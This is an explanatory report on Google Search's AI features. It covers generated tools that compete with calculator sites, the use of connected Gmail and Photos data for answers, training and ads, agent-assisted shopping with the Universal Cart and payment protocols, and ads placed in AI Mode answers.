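The formula doesn't show which lender would offer a borrower 6%. That depends on current offers and the borrower's finances, so Search can't easily copy a site that has access to lenders' systems. Search Engine Journal expects tools that rely on private data, user accounts or connections to other services to be safer for longer.

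Comparison sites are somewhere in between. The researchers clearly had product comparisons in mind, since their test requests included "Which phone is the best?" and "Compare the best air fryers on the market". A generated table can collect prices and specifications from public pages, but someone still has to test the products. The sites that did the testing could lose visitors to a table built from their own reviews.

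How much Search threatens simple apps depends on what Google eventually releases. The scholarship dashboard already does the job of a basic tracking app. PPC Land's *Google opens Canvas in AI Mode to all U.S. users* said that a user can start with a simple search and end up with a working tool in Canvas. An app that several people share, or that has to connect to a bank account, would be harder to replace.

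Some software companies use free converters or website graders to introduce people to their paid products, so they could lose customers as well as visitors. Search Engine Journal advised marketing agencies to think carefully before proposing another calculator, and to look for tools that use a client's own data.

When thousands of people use an established calculator, someone is likely to notice and report a mistake. A generated calculator may have only one user, who probably can't tell from a precise-looking monthly payment that the code mishandled the interest rate.

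No one has yet published measurements of how much traffic tool sites have lost to generative UI. Search Console has had a report on AI features since June, but in August it still showed only how often a site's pages appeared, not how many people clicked. It also did not separate generated tools from ordinary AI Overviews.

Site owners can still check whether clicks to their calculators have fallen since August. Comparing those clicks with clicks to articles on the same site would help separate the effect of generated tools from a general fall in traffic, but would not prove the cause.

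## What personal data can Search use, and who controls it?

With Personal Intelligence, AI Mode can use a user's email and photos as well as the web. The feature stays off until the user connects Gmail or Google Photos to Search. Since 16 October 2026, Google's privacy policy has allowed the company to use some of the connected data to personalise ads.

### How a booking email gets into an answer

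Suppose someone has a hotel confirmation for Lisbon in Gmail and asks AI Mode, "Where should we have dinner on our trip?" The question includes no city or date. On its help page about connecting apps, Google describes how Search might handle a request like this:

1. The model looks in the user's emails and photos for the hotel reservation and flight itinerary.
2. It also looks for restaurants the user visited on earlier trips.
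3. It summarises what it has found, which here might be the hotel's address, the dates and a liking for seafood.
4. It recommends restaurants near the hotel that fit the summary.

Google treats the summary in step 3 differently from the email it came from. Most of the disagreement about Personal Intelligence is about what Google may do with that summary after the dinner.

### Which apps people can connect

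Users must be at least 18 and signed in to a personal Google Account. In the account's personalisation settings, they can connect Google Photos (in some regions) and Google Workspace, the group of apps that includes Gmail.

One connection covers all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels, Translate and the Discover feed of suggested articles. The help page doesn't describe a way to let AI Mode read a hotel booking in the inbox without also giving Shopping access to the inbox.

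Google promised in May to add Calendar. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* later listed Calendar among the apps that Personal Intelligence could use, without distinguishing between AI Mode and the Gemini app. On 23 November, Stein (2026) announced connections to Google Drive, the Gemini app and Google Wallet, which holds items such as tickets and boarding passes, in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Wallet came first and the other two were due within a few weeks.

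It isn't clear whether people who connected Workspace so Search could use their Gmail will have to give permission again for Drive. An April version of the help page said a Workspace connection would later include Calendar and Drive, but Google's summary of the November announcement describes connecting Drive as opt-in.

In the US, people can also link outside services to AI Mode, as Google's *Connect more of your apps to Search* explains. With Instacart connected, for example, AI Mode can add ingredients to a grocery cart. Search Engine Journal notes that these links are separate from Personal Intelligence.

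### Where it is available

Google first released Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in the US on 14 January 2026. Later that month, it extended the feature to Pro and Ultra subscribers who used AI Mode (Google, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*). On 17 March, Google began to offer it to people in the US without a subscription (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In May, Google expanded the AI Mode version to nearly 200 countries and territories in 98 languages, also without a subscription.

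Google does not appear to have said whether the nearly 200 countries and territories with the AI Mode version include the EU, the UK and Switzerland. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reports that Google left out all three "for now", along with the other countries of the European Economic Area, when it released the Gemini app's version worldwide. Google could leave out these more than 30 countries from AI Mode too and still reach nearly 200, because a full list of countries and territories has about 250 entries.

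Google does not appear to have explained the exclusion either. European law is a likely reason. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to get users' specific consent before it combines their personal data across its services. That law doesn't apply in the UK or Switzerland, but both have their own data protection laws, and companies often treat the whole region as a single market when they launch products.

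### What Google keeps, trains on and lets people read

Google saves the user's questions and AI Mode's answers in a record called Search Services History, so in the Lisbon example the record could contain the hotel's name and the dates of the stay. Google keeps the history for a period the user chooses, or indefinitely, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. The older setting, which this one is gradually replacing, offered automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months. Google has described 18 months as the default for its main activity settings, but it isn't clear whether that covers the new history. Tom's Guide's *Google just changed a major privacy setting* warned that, by default, the history may also store images, audio and video that people submit.

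Google says Search does not train its AI models directly on anyone's inbox or photo library, but it does train them on users' questions, its answers, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences it draws from emails and photos to produce those answers. If an email is short or especially relevant, Google says, "the summary may just be the email". This could easily happen with a two-line hotel confirmation. So the claim in some coverage that Google doesn't train on Gmail is accurate only for emails that Search never uses in an answer.

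Google's human reviewers, who include outside contractors, also read some of this data to find poor or harmful answers and suggest better ones. They can see summaries and excerpts of emails, but not the photos themselves, unless the user submits feedback or Google is investigating abuse or harm. Google says it reduces the personal information in the data before both review and training, and separates the data from the user's account before review. It advises users not to connect apps that hold anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

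### How the promise about ads changed

Google had promised since 2017 not to show ads based on people's Gmail messages. As recently as May 2026, Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* extended the promise to everything people store in Drive, Gmail and Photos. When Fast Company asked whether Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads outside AI Mode, a spokesperson said this was "not the case today".

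On 16 October, Google added an exception to its privacy policy. The policy still rules out personalised ads based on Drive, Gmail or Photos, except for users who make that data available to Google services with personalised ads. Sood (2026) reported the change a week later in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*.

Google gives Personal Intelligence as its example of users choosing to make data available, so connecting Gmail to Search counts as making that choice. This also applies to people who connected Gmail in the spring, when the policy had no exception.

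Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is "entirely opt-in" and that ads will not be based directly on the inbox or photo library. But Google says on its help page, as cited in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026), that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos to personalise what people see, and that "That same info may be used to show you ads". Google would not need to reopen the Lisbon confirmation to advertise a boat tour there, because the summary already contains the city and dates.

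Google says advertisers get no access to the inbox or photos. Google also doesn't use Gmail and Photos data for ads when people access that data through the Gemini app rather than Search, according to *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026). That distinction may be harder to maintain once people can connect the Gemini app to AI Mode, because a detail from an email could then pass through a Gemini chat into Search.

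### What outsiders have been able to check

Google publishes old versions of its privacy policy, so several writers could compare the texts and confirm the change in October. Shah also checked the account settings and found that when people disconnect an app, Google warns them that it can still use data it has already collected.

These checks show only what Google tells its users, not what its systems do with a particular email. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people with connected apps see different ads. A researcher could run one by setting up two new accounts with the same search history and the same Lisbon hotel booking in Gmail, then connecting Gmail on only one of them. If ads for Lisbon hotels and tours appeared much more often on the connected account, the booking would be the likely cause.

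Training and human review are harder to test because they happen inside Google. An outsider would need the company's records to find out how well it removes names from summaries or how many whole emails reach reviewers.

### Objections, and Google's replies

An inbox can reveal things that its owner never typed into a search engine. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company that email shows travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts behaviour better than browsing does. A series of clinic appointments could reveal an illness even if no message named it. Google says it doesn't personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation. This policy meaningfully limits ads, but it doesn't stop the model from inferring an illness when it writes an answer.

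Email also contains information about people who never agreed to share it. David Pierce of The Verge gave Google's Spark agent access to his Gmail, and it worked out his wife's dietary preferences, his children's exact ages and the names of his whole family. He wrote that seeing Spark treat the data as something to mine "just feels bad". Spark is part of the Gemini app, so his test doesn't show what AI Mode would find, but AI Mode can draw on the same inbox. Google comes closest to addressing this concern with its promise to reduce personal information before training and review. The help page doesn't describe any way for relatives to stop their messages from being summarised.

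Personalisation can also be wrong. If a user booked the Lisbon hotel for their parents, AI Mode might plan the trip as if the user were going, and perhaps infer that the user likes quiet hotels near museums. Google acknowledges that Personal Intelligence makes mistakes and tells users to correct them with a follow-up question. This works when the mistake is visible in the answer, but is less useful when a wrong inference changes a list of recommendations without the user noticing.

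Other critics doubt that opting in is always a considered choice. Ghedin (2026) argued in *Blink and you missed it* that Google nags people to try its AI features so often that they can easily share something without noticing. Fast Company raised a similar concern about pop-ups in the Gemini app. Google replies that nothing is connected unless the user connects it. This is true, but a person who wants restaurant tips based on a booking must also accept the rules on training and review. Mehrotra (2026) noted in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* that opting out also limits Personal Intelligence.

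Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objected to the lack of clear information before the policy changed. "It's unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company", she told Fast Company. The October policy at least states the exception openly, but people could rely on the earlier assurance for only a few months.

As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no public response to the change from data protection authorities or campaign groups. The law probably varies by country. Taiwan requires companies to stop using personal data for marketing once the person objects. A 2024 plan by South Korea's regulator would let advertisers use some data about online behaviour without consent if the data did not identify anyone. The site did not examine whether either rule covers summaries of a person's email.

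### How to limit what Search uses

To disconnect an app, users open their Google Account and go to "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings", then "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services". Gmail and Photos are under "Connected Content Apps". Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* says the company has been releasing the new settings gradually, which may be why Ghedin could not find this screen in his account.

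| Action | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Workspace and Photos | Search stops drawing on those apps | Details already in Search Services History, which Google can still use for ads and training |
| Delete the original email or photo | Search can't use it for new answers | Details that Search saved from it earlier |
| Delete Search Services History | Google removes the saved questions and answers | The connection, so new answers can add more details |
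| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Search stops tailoring results to the user's interests and activity | Saved history, and the use of current location, language and recent searches |
| Search in an Incognito window without signing in | Google doesn't save the search to the account | Results that depend on location and language |

Someone who wants to remove the Lisbon trip from Search therefore needs to disconnect Gmail and delete the history. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete the old answers, and while Gmail stays connected, Search can read the booking again the next time it is relevant. Some data may remain even after both steps. Google's help page doesn't explain what happens to summaries that reviewers have already seen or that the company has already used in training, and a copy with no link to the account would be hard to find and delete.

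Turning off Personalized Recommendations has a broader effect because the setting also covers the user's profile, saved places and linked outside services. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* says a search for "pizza near me" still works afterwards and saved home and work addresses stay available.

Search has fewer options than the Gemini app for getting a single answer without personalization. The Gemini app has a "Try without personalization" button for individual responses, and offers temporary chats that Google doesn't save to the account. The Search help page on connected apps doesn't mention a similar button for AI Mode, so the simplest method is to ask the question in an Incognito window.

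## How does shopping through Search's agents work?

In the United States, people can now save products from different shops in one basket in Google Search and buy some of them without opening the shop's website. The shop still sells and ships the goods. Google's AI can also place an order on a shop's website once the shopper has confirmed it. Google does not appear to have launched a way for agents in Search to buy something without the shopper's final confirmation.

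### The Universal Cart

Google promised the Universal Cart for the summer in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026). On 15 October, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) announced that it was rolling out in the US in Search and the Gemini app. The announcement did not mention the planned YouTube and Gmail versions, according to *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026).

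Someone can save a handbag in AI Mode and add a sweater in the Gemini app the next day. Google watches both items and sends a notification when one gets cheaper or comes back into stock. The cart also finds discount codes and suggests which of the user's payment cards offers the best perks. In May, Google promised to warn people building a computer if the parts did not fit together, but Rijo found no sign of this feature in the October announcement.

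Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair as participating shops, along with many shops that use Shopify's software. By late October, ordinary US results had "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons. Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, gives the example of a phone case from Casely, which was not among the shops Google named. A discount code shown in the panel cut the price from $70 to $59.50.

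Shoppers can pay with Google Pay in the cart or move the items to the shop's own site. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) describes the move as a one-way handoff, so changes made on the shop's site presumably don't show up in Google's cart.

### Price tracking and "Buy for me"

Google introduced agentic checkout in November 2025. The shopper chooses a product, including its size and colour, and sets a target price. When the price falls to the target, Google sends an alert. The shopper can then tap "Buy for me with GPay" and confirm the item, payment method and address, after which Google's agent places the order on the shop's website.

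Google asks the shopper to confirm each of these purchases, so PPC Land's *Google launches agentic checkout and AI shopping tools for holiday season* goes too far in calling them autonomous. If the total rises after the confirmation, the purchase fails and Google does not charge the card.

| Feature | Where | Shops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Cart | US, in Search and the Gemini app | The six named chains, many Shopify merchants and some others | Live since October 2026 |
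| Buying on Google's own pages | Eligible products in the US, Canada and Australia | Selected merchants | In AI Mode since January 2026; in some ordinary US results since May |
| Agentic checkout | US and Australia, in English | Selected shops that accept Google Pay; the first included Wayfair, Chewy and Quince | Live since November 2025 in the US |
| Purchases within limits set in advance | Gemini Spark first | Not announced | Planned in May 2026 |

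Google's May plan also included Britain at a later date, but not the European Union. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) links the omission to an EU fine in July for favouring Google's own services in search results.

### Where the product data comes from

The cart and the price alerts rely on the Shopping Graph, Google's database of more than 60 billion product listings, up from more than 50 billion in November 2025. A listing is probably closer to one shop's offer than to one product, so the same shoe from ten retailers could count as ten listings.

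Shops supply their data through Merchant Center, Google's tool for managing product listings. They send product feeds, which list items with details such as prices, pictures and availability, and add their return policies and contact information. Google says that to get a "Buy" button for checkout on Google, shops must also mark eligible products with the label `native_commerce` and connect their own systems to Google's. Since May, shops have been able to add "conversational attributes", which describe products in the way people ask about them.

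Google said in November 2025 that it refreshed 2 billion Shopping Graph listings every hour, or about 4% of the total at the time. A listing's price or stock level can therefore be out of date, so the shop has to check both again at checkout.

### One purchase from request to order

Two technical standards cover the purchase itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets AI agents and shops exchange product, basket and checkout information. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and launched it in January 2026. Without a shared standard, every shop would need a separate connection to every AI service, as Handa and Gupta (2026) explain in *Under the Hood*.

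The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user authorised, which matters most when an agent buys something while the user is away. Google's current checkout can work without AP2. In April, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in.

Suppose a shopper asks for red running shoes in size 9 for no more than $100. With both standards in use, the purchase would go roughly like this:

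1. The agent interprets the request. Google holds the conversation, and the shop doesn't need to see it.
2. The agent finds a $110 pair in the Shopping Graph. It also reads a file on the shop's website that lists what the shop's systems can handle, such as discount codes and Google Pay.
3. The agent asks the shop to open a checkout. The shop confirms that it has the shoes, applies a 10% discount code and returns a price of $99. The shop controls this basket and its price, while Google displays them.
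4. The shop digitally signs its offer. The shopper sees the final basket and approves it, which creates two signed records called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both are tied to the shop's exact offer, so a later change to the price or colour would be detectable.
5. Google Wallet supplies the payment credentials in protected form, and the shop's payment company charges the card.
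6. The shop confirms the order and ships the shoes. Both companies keep a record. Google keeps its copy until the user asks for its deletion, and the shop follows its own retention rules.

The shop remains the seller of record, meaning the business legally responsible for the sale. The shopper has to accept the shop's terms and conditions during checkout.

When a shop needs something the agent can't provide, such as a choice of delivery slot, the shop can send the shopper to its own site to finish the purchase. UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives another example, a shop that requires extra verification for orders over $500.

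If the shopper wants the agent to wait for a sale and buy without asking again, step 4 changes. The shopper signs the limits in advance: this model, red, size 9, $100 at most. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the purchase with its own digital key, and the shop must check the order against the limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent can't use the same permission for another order unless it has received a rejection of the first, which should stop it from buying two pairs.

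An earlier version of AP2 also lets a seller bring the user back into the purchase when the instructions are too vague. In its example, someone wants two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000, and the seller has three kinds of qualifying seats. The seller can ask the user to choose or supply the cheapest.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing?

On its help page for agentic checkout, Google currently tells shoppers to contact the merchant about wrong items, returns and late deliveries. UCP's *Core concepts* describes the business as typically "retaining financial liability" for the transaction. A shop could therefore have to pay for the return if Google's agent chooses the wrong shoes.

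AP2 would improve the evidence in disputes. A card network could compare the signed basket with the shopper's complaint, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the protocol lets each payment network decide who pays. AP2's early guide says responsibility should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the AI agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong.

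The last column below is an inference from these documents, not a set of legal rules.

| What happens | What the records show | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks blue shoes and the shopper approves the basket | The shopper signed for blue shoes | The shopper, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent buys blue shoes although the signed limits specify red | The order breaks the limits | Unsettled; the shop may be in a weak position because it should have checked |
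| The agent buys red shoes that meet every limit but don't suit the shopper | The order matches the limits | The shopper, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The shop never sends the shoes | A payment but no proof of delivery | The shop |

The third case may be the most common, because people rarely state everything they care about. The shopper never mentioned wide feet. A signed list of limits proves what the agent had permission to buy, which can help the shop even when the agent made a poor choice.

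US law doesn't yet give a clear answer for the second case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Under that law, a first question would be whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points to a similar gap in Regulation E, which covers US electronic transfers such as debit card payments but doesn't settle who is liable when an agent misreads an instruction.

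Stolen cards create a separate risk for shops. Google's UCP checkout uses the card numbers people have saved with Google. For these cards, Stripe's *Liability shift for Google Pay charges* says that the merchant remains liable for fraud unless the payment goes through 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card's issuer. Without that check, a shop could lose both the goods and the payment.

Returns could also be awkward under AP2. Massar objects in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2 gives shoppers no way to start a return or dispute without an agent. He expects shops to create their own procedures for this. A shopper can still contact the shop directly, but may find it harder to use the signed records that way.

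### What merchants could gain or lose

Google tells merchants that a shorter checkout can reduce how many people give up before paying. It is also rolling out a report in some countries that compares how often a merchant's brand and similar brands appear in its AI features. Google has not published sales results showing whether the cart brings shops more orders or just routes the same orders through Google.

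Shops have more reason to worry about the people who don't buy. Shoppers abandon almost 70% of online baskets, according to industry data in PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* (2026). Shops win some of these shoppers back with emails and ads, but they can't see an item saved in the Universal Cart until the shopper transfers it. If 100 people saved the running shoes and 30 bought them through Google, the shop would know about the 30 buyers but couldn't email the other 70.

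The shop could still reach those 70 by cutting its price, because Google would alert them. That may be good for shoppers, but it makes price more important and gives shops less chance to win customers with advice or a well-designed website. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) also predicted that the cart would change how advertisers follow up on abandoned purchases.

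Google says the shop keeps the customer relationship and receives the customer's details after a sale. It also says connecting to UCP doesn't improve a product's ranking, although only connected products get a purchase button. Google plans to let shoppers sign up for a shop's marketing during checkout. On the results page Rijo examined, "Visit site" was still the largest button.

When UCP launched in January, critics also worried that shops might use personal data to charge some people more. Google replied that merchants can't show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. That would not necessarily stop a shop from offering different discounts to different people.

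It is hard to tell how many people buy this way. Google says people shop across its services more than a billion times a day, but that figure predates the cart and does not count completed purchases. In October, the search consultant Glenn Gabe reported that adding a product to the cart took two clicks, the first of which opened the options. He did not report whether the right product arrived.

No one appears to have independently tested purchases by Google's agents. A useful test would give the agent a few hundred precise orders and count wrong items, missed discounts and failed payments. It would also include returns, since a purchase that goes smoothly can still be difficult to refund.

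### How OpenAI and Amazon approach agent shopping

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in autumn 2025 but soon shifted its focus to helping people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On 13 November 2026, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which it developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

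OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's actual card details. The user must approve every purchase and pass a security check. Shops can accept these payments with their existing systems, without first building a UCP connection, but their websites must not block the agents. The wallet is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

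When Google launched UCP in January, Amazon was blocking other companies' shopping agents to protect its advertising business, according to PPC Land's *Google launches protocol for AI agents to shop across platforms*. In April, Amazon joined the council that helps steer UCP, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe. Membership doesn't by itself give Google's agents access to Amazon's shop, and Google did not name Amazon among the shops in the Universal Cart.

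## How are ads placed in AI answers, and what do advertisers make of them?

Google shows ads above, below and inside its AI answers. In May 2026 it also presented formats in which Gemini writes part of the ad for a particular question. Advertisers can't target AI answers, keep their ads out of them or see separate results for them. Third-party tests of AI Max, the setting Google recommends for getting ads into these positions, have mostly been unfavourable, but they covered search ads in general, not just those in AI answers.

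### From keywords to whole questions

In ordinary search advertising, an advertiser chooses keywords and sets how closely a search has to match them. A shop that sells pool equipment might choose "pool vacuum cleaners". With exact match, its ad can appear when someone searches for that or for something with the same meaning. Phrase match also allows longer searches that include that meaning, such as "quiet pool vacuum cleaners for small pools". Broad match allows related searches that may not contain any of the words. Google then runs an auction among the matching ads, and if the shop's ad appears, the shop pays when someone clicks it.

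This works less well for long questions, which few advertisers would think to use as keywords. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* gives the example "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The person hasn't asked for a product, but the AI Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool. Google's systems use both the question and the overview to infer that the person might buy something, and can then show an ad for pool vacuum cleaners. So the text that Google's model writes affects which companies can advertise next to it.

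To appear inside an overview, an ad has to win the auction and be relevant to both the question and the answer. As of July, Google showed these ads only in English and in 12 countries. It did not show them for sensitive subjects such as healthcare, finance, gambling and politics. Ads above and below the overview could appear in more than 200 markets.

Most of the ads have appeared on shorter searches than the pool question. Adthena, which sells software for monitoring search ads, analysed 29.1 million queries and found that over 60% of ad appearances in AI Overviews were on searches of three or four words, according to PPC Land.

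Estimates of how often AI Mode shows ads differ widely. According to PPC Land, the data company Similarweb found ads on nearly 30% of "ad-eligible" queries, while Adthena reported 5.8% for the US. Both figures could be right if only about a fifth of queries were eligible, but the companies have not reconciled them.

### The formats Google presented in May

Google announced the new ad formats on 20 May at Google Marketing Live, its yearly event for advertisers, and described them in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026).

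| Format | Where it appears | What Gemini does | How the advertiser pays | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | AI Mode | Writes an ad for the user's question, plus an explanation of the product | Not announced | US test |
| Highlighted Answers | Inside a list of recommendations in AI Mode | Adds an explanation to the advertiser's own material | Not announced | US test |
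| Direct Offers | AI Mode, at first only in a product view | Decides when to show a discount; will also put together bundles | Per click in the pilot | US pilot |
| Business Agent for Leads | Inside an ad in ordinary Search | Answers questions in a chat | Not announced | Open US test, in English |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | Ordinary Search | Explains why a product may suit the shopper | Not announced | Planned for the US later in 2026 |

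Google's example of a Conversational Discovery ad begins with someone who wants an easy way to make their house smell like a spa or a rainy forest. Gemini writes an ad that highlights the product features relevant to that request. Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google’s New AI Ad Features* describes a sample ad for a fragrance diffuser from Pura.

A Highlighted Answer is a paid entry in a list that AI Mode would give anyway. For example, someone who asks for the best language apps before a trip might see Duolingo in the list, labeled "Sponsored".

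Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini summarises information about the product next to the advertiser's own text. It is independent in the sense that advertisers don't write it, but it is unlikely to recommend a competitor. Google earns money from the ad, and it describes the similar text in AI-powered Shopping ads as "highlighting why your product may be the right choice".

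Direct Offers began as a pilot in January. Retailers upload discounts, and Google's AI selects shoppers who seem close enough to buying that an offer might persuade them. Two people looking at the same rug could therefore see different offers. Ginny Marvin, who represents Google Ads to advertisers, promised at the time that the AI would never "invent" a deal, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). In May, Google began letting Gemini combine a retailer's products and promotions into a bundle within limits the retailer sets. Advertisers can also cap the value of their offers, according to Google's *Direct Offers*. During the pilot, they paid per click out of their existing budgets, as CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered ‘Direct Offers’ for retailers* reported.

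The Business Agent for Leads replaces a contact form with a chat. A student comparing universities can click "Chat" in a university's ad and ask about courses, and the agent answers using the university's website. Google's *Business Agent for Leads* promises answers "without the risk of hallucination". That promise is too strong, because AI Overviews also draw on web pages and still make mistakes. If the agent misread a page and told the student about a scholarship that had closed, the university would have to correct the mistake.

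Google hasn't said whether advertisers pay the same for a click on "Chat" as for a click through to their website. A "Chat" click could count as a paid click, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, defines paid clicks broadly as "engagement by users" in a filing quoted in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

### Ads after follow-up questions

On 28 October, Google launched "multiturn ads" in the US, which appear under answers to follow-up questions in AI Mode. It also extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the UK by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

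Schwartz tried the new ads on 6 November, and *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes the session from his screenshots. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five, compared them in a table and asked whether he used an iPhone or an Android phone. Four product ads followed, including one for the $1,599.99 Samsung phone that the answer had just recommended.

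He replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether Apple's foldable model needed a case. AI Mode highly recommended one, listed two Apple cases and named two other makers. Four more ads appeared under this answer, including one for a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, a brand the answer had not mentioned. More ads followed his third and fourth follow-ups.

A conversation can therefore contain many more ads than a single search, and each question gives Google more detail about what the person might buy. One session isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and Google has not published a figure. Google told investors in October that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*), which gives it a reason to add more ads.

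Other additions came in quick succession:

- In October, Google tested a way for advertisers to add a Direct Offer to their campaigns as a separate item, according to Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*.
- In early November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, found up to four ads in the response to a single question, though he wasn't sure this was new.
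- AI Mode also gained ads for local retailers (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

### Who can appear, and who can stay out

For most of 2026, advertisers had to let Google automate some decisions about their ads before the ads could appear inside AI answers. Google mainly recommended two products for this, AI Max and Performance Max. AI Max is a setting for search campaigns that matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's chosen keywords, rewrites the ad's text and can send people to a different page of the advertiser's site. Performance Max is a type of campaign in which Google's systems also decide where across its services to show the ads.

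Many advertisers thought they had to use one of the two. After the May event, Marvin explained that broad match keywords were enough, according to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. In September, Google began a small experiment with exact and phrase match. By December this was no longer an experiment, as Google confirmed to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

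The pool shop's choice of settings now has these effects:

| Shop's setting | Can its ad appear in an AI answer to "pool vacuum cleaners"? | Can it appear for "why is my pool green"? | Can it use formats such as Highlighted Answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or phrase match | Yes | No | No |
| Broad match without AI Max | Yes | Yes | No, as Marvin described the rules in September |
| AI Max or Performance Max | Yes | Yes | Yes |

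A "yes" only means the ad can enter the auction. None of these settings lets the shop advertise only in AI answers or only in ordinary search results. Before the change, a shop could largely avoid AI answers by using only exact and phrase match. Now its ads may appear there whenever someone searches directly for a product.

Google is also moving some advertisers to AI Max without waiting for them to opt in. In September it began converting campaigns that used two older automation settings. It plans to convert Dynamic Search Ads, which are matched to searches based on a website's content, in February 2027.

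### What advertisers can see

Google counts ads in AI answers together with other ads near the top of the results page. If the pool shop gets 100 clicks from "pool vacuum cleaners", it can't tell how many came from AI Mode, let alone from a third follow-up question. Marvin said Google was still considering what reports to offer.

The list of searches that triggered an ad has also become harder to interpret. Since May, it can show Google's AI-generated guess at what the person wanted instead of the words they typed. The question about the green pool could appear as something like "pool cleaning equipment". The shop might conclude that people were looking for equipment when they were trying to get rid of algae.

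AI Brief is Google's main answer to complaints about control. It lets advertisers give AI Max instructions in plain language, such as "never mention prices", and shows them sample ads and searches in advance. When Marvin described it, Google planned to release it over the following months, first for AI Max search campaigns in English.

### Does AI Max pay?

The most widely quoted outside result comes from Smarter Ecommerce, an Austrian company that sells campaign software and agency services to online shops. Its November 2025 analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns found that AI Max brought in about 35% less revenue per dollar of advertising (the "return on ad spend") than traditional match types, according to PPC Land.

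Suppose a shop spends $10,000 on ads and normally gets $4 in sales for each dollar:

- Normal return: $10,000 × 4 = $40,000 in sales
- Return 35% lower: $10,000 × 2.6 = $26,000 in sales

The shop loses $14,000 in sales on the same budget. If it keeps 30% of each sale after paying for the goods, a $2,000 profit after advertising becomes a $2,200 loss. To get back to $40,000 in sales, it would have to spend about $15,400 on ads.

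This assumes that the whole budget goes through AI Max. In the accounts Smarter Ecommerce studied, AI Max made up only 0.57% of spending. At that share, $57 of the $10,000 would go through AI Max and the shop would lose about $80 in sales.

The analysis was also not a controlled experiment. AI Max looks for searches that an advertiser's keywords miss, and the people making those searches may be less ready to buy. It is also unclear what the 35% compares. PPC Land describes a comparison with other match types in the same campaigns, while Ryan and Scharmüller compare AI Max with broad match campaigns in Smarter Ecommerce's own podcast, *Google AI Max is A TRAP*. Smarter Ecommerce also benefits if shops decide they need expert help with Google's automation.

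The company's later results, from early 2026, were more mixed. Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC’s Data Reveals About AI Max Performance*, which describes data from more than 250 campaigns, reports that the total value of sales and other conversions rose by 13%. But each new conversion typically cost 16% more, and returns varied widely between campaigns, according to Smarter Ecommerce's *Growing Ecommerce*. These results don't necessarily contradict the first analysis, because a shop can sell more in total while paying more for each extra sale.

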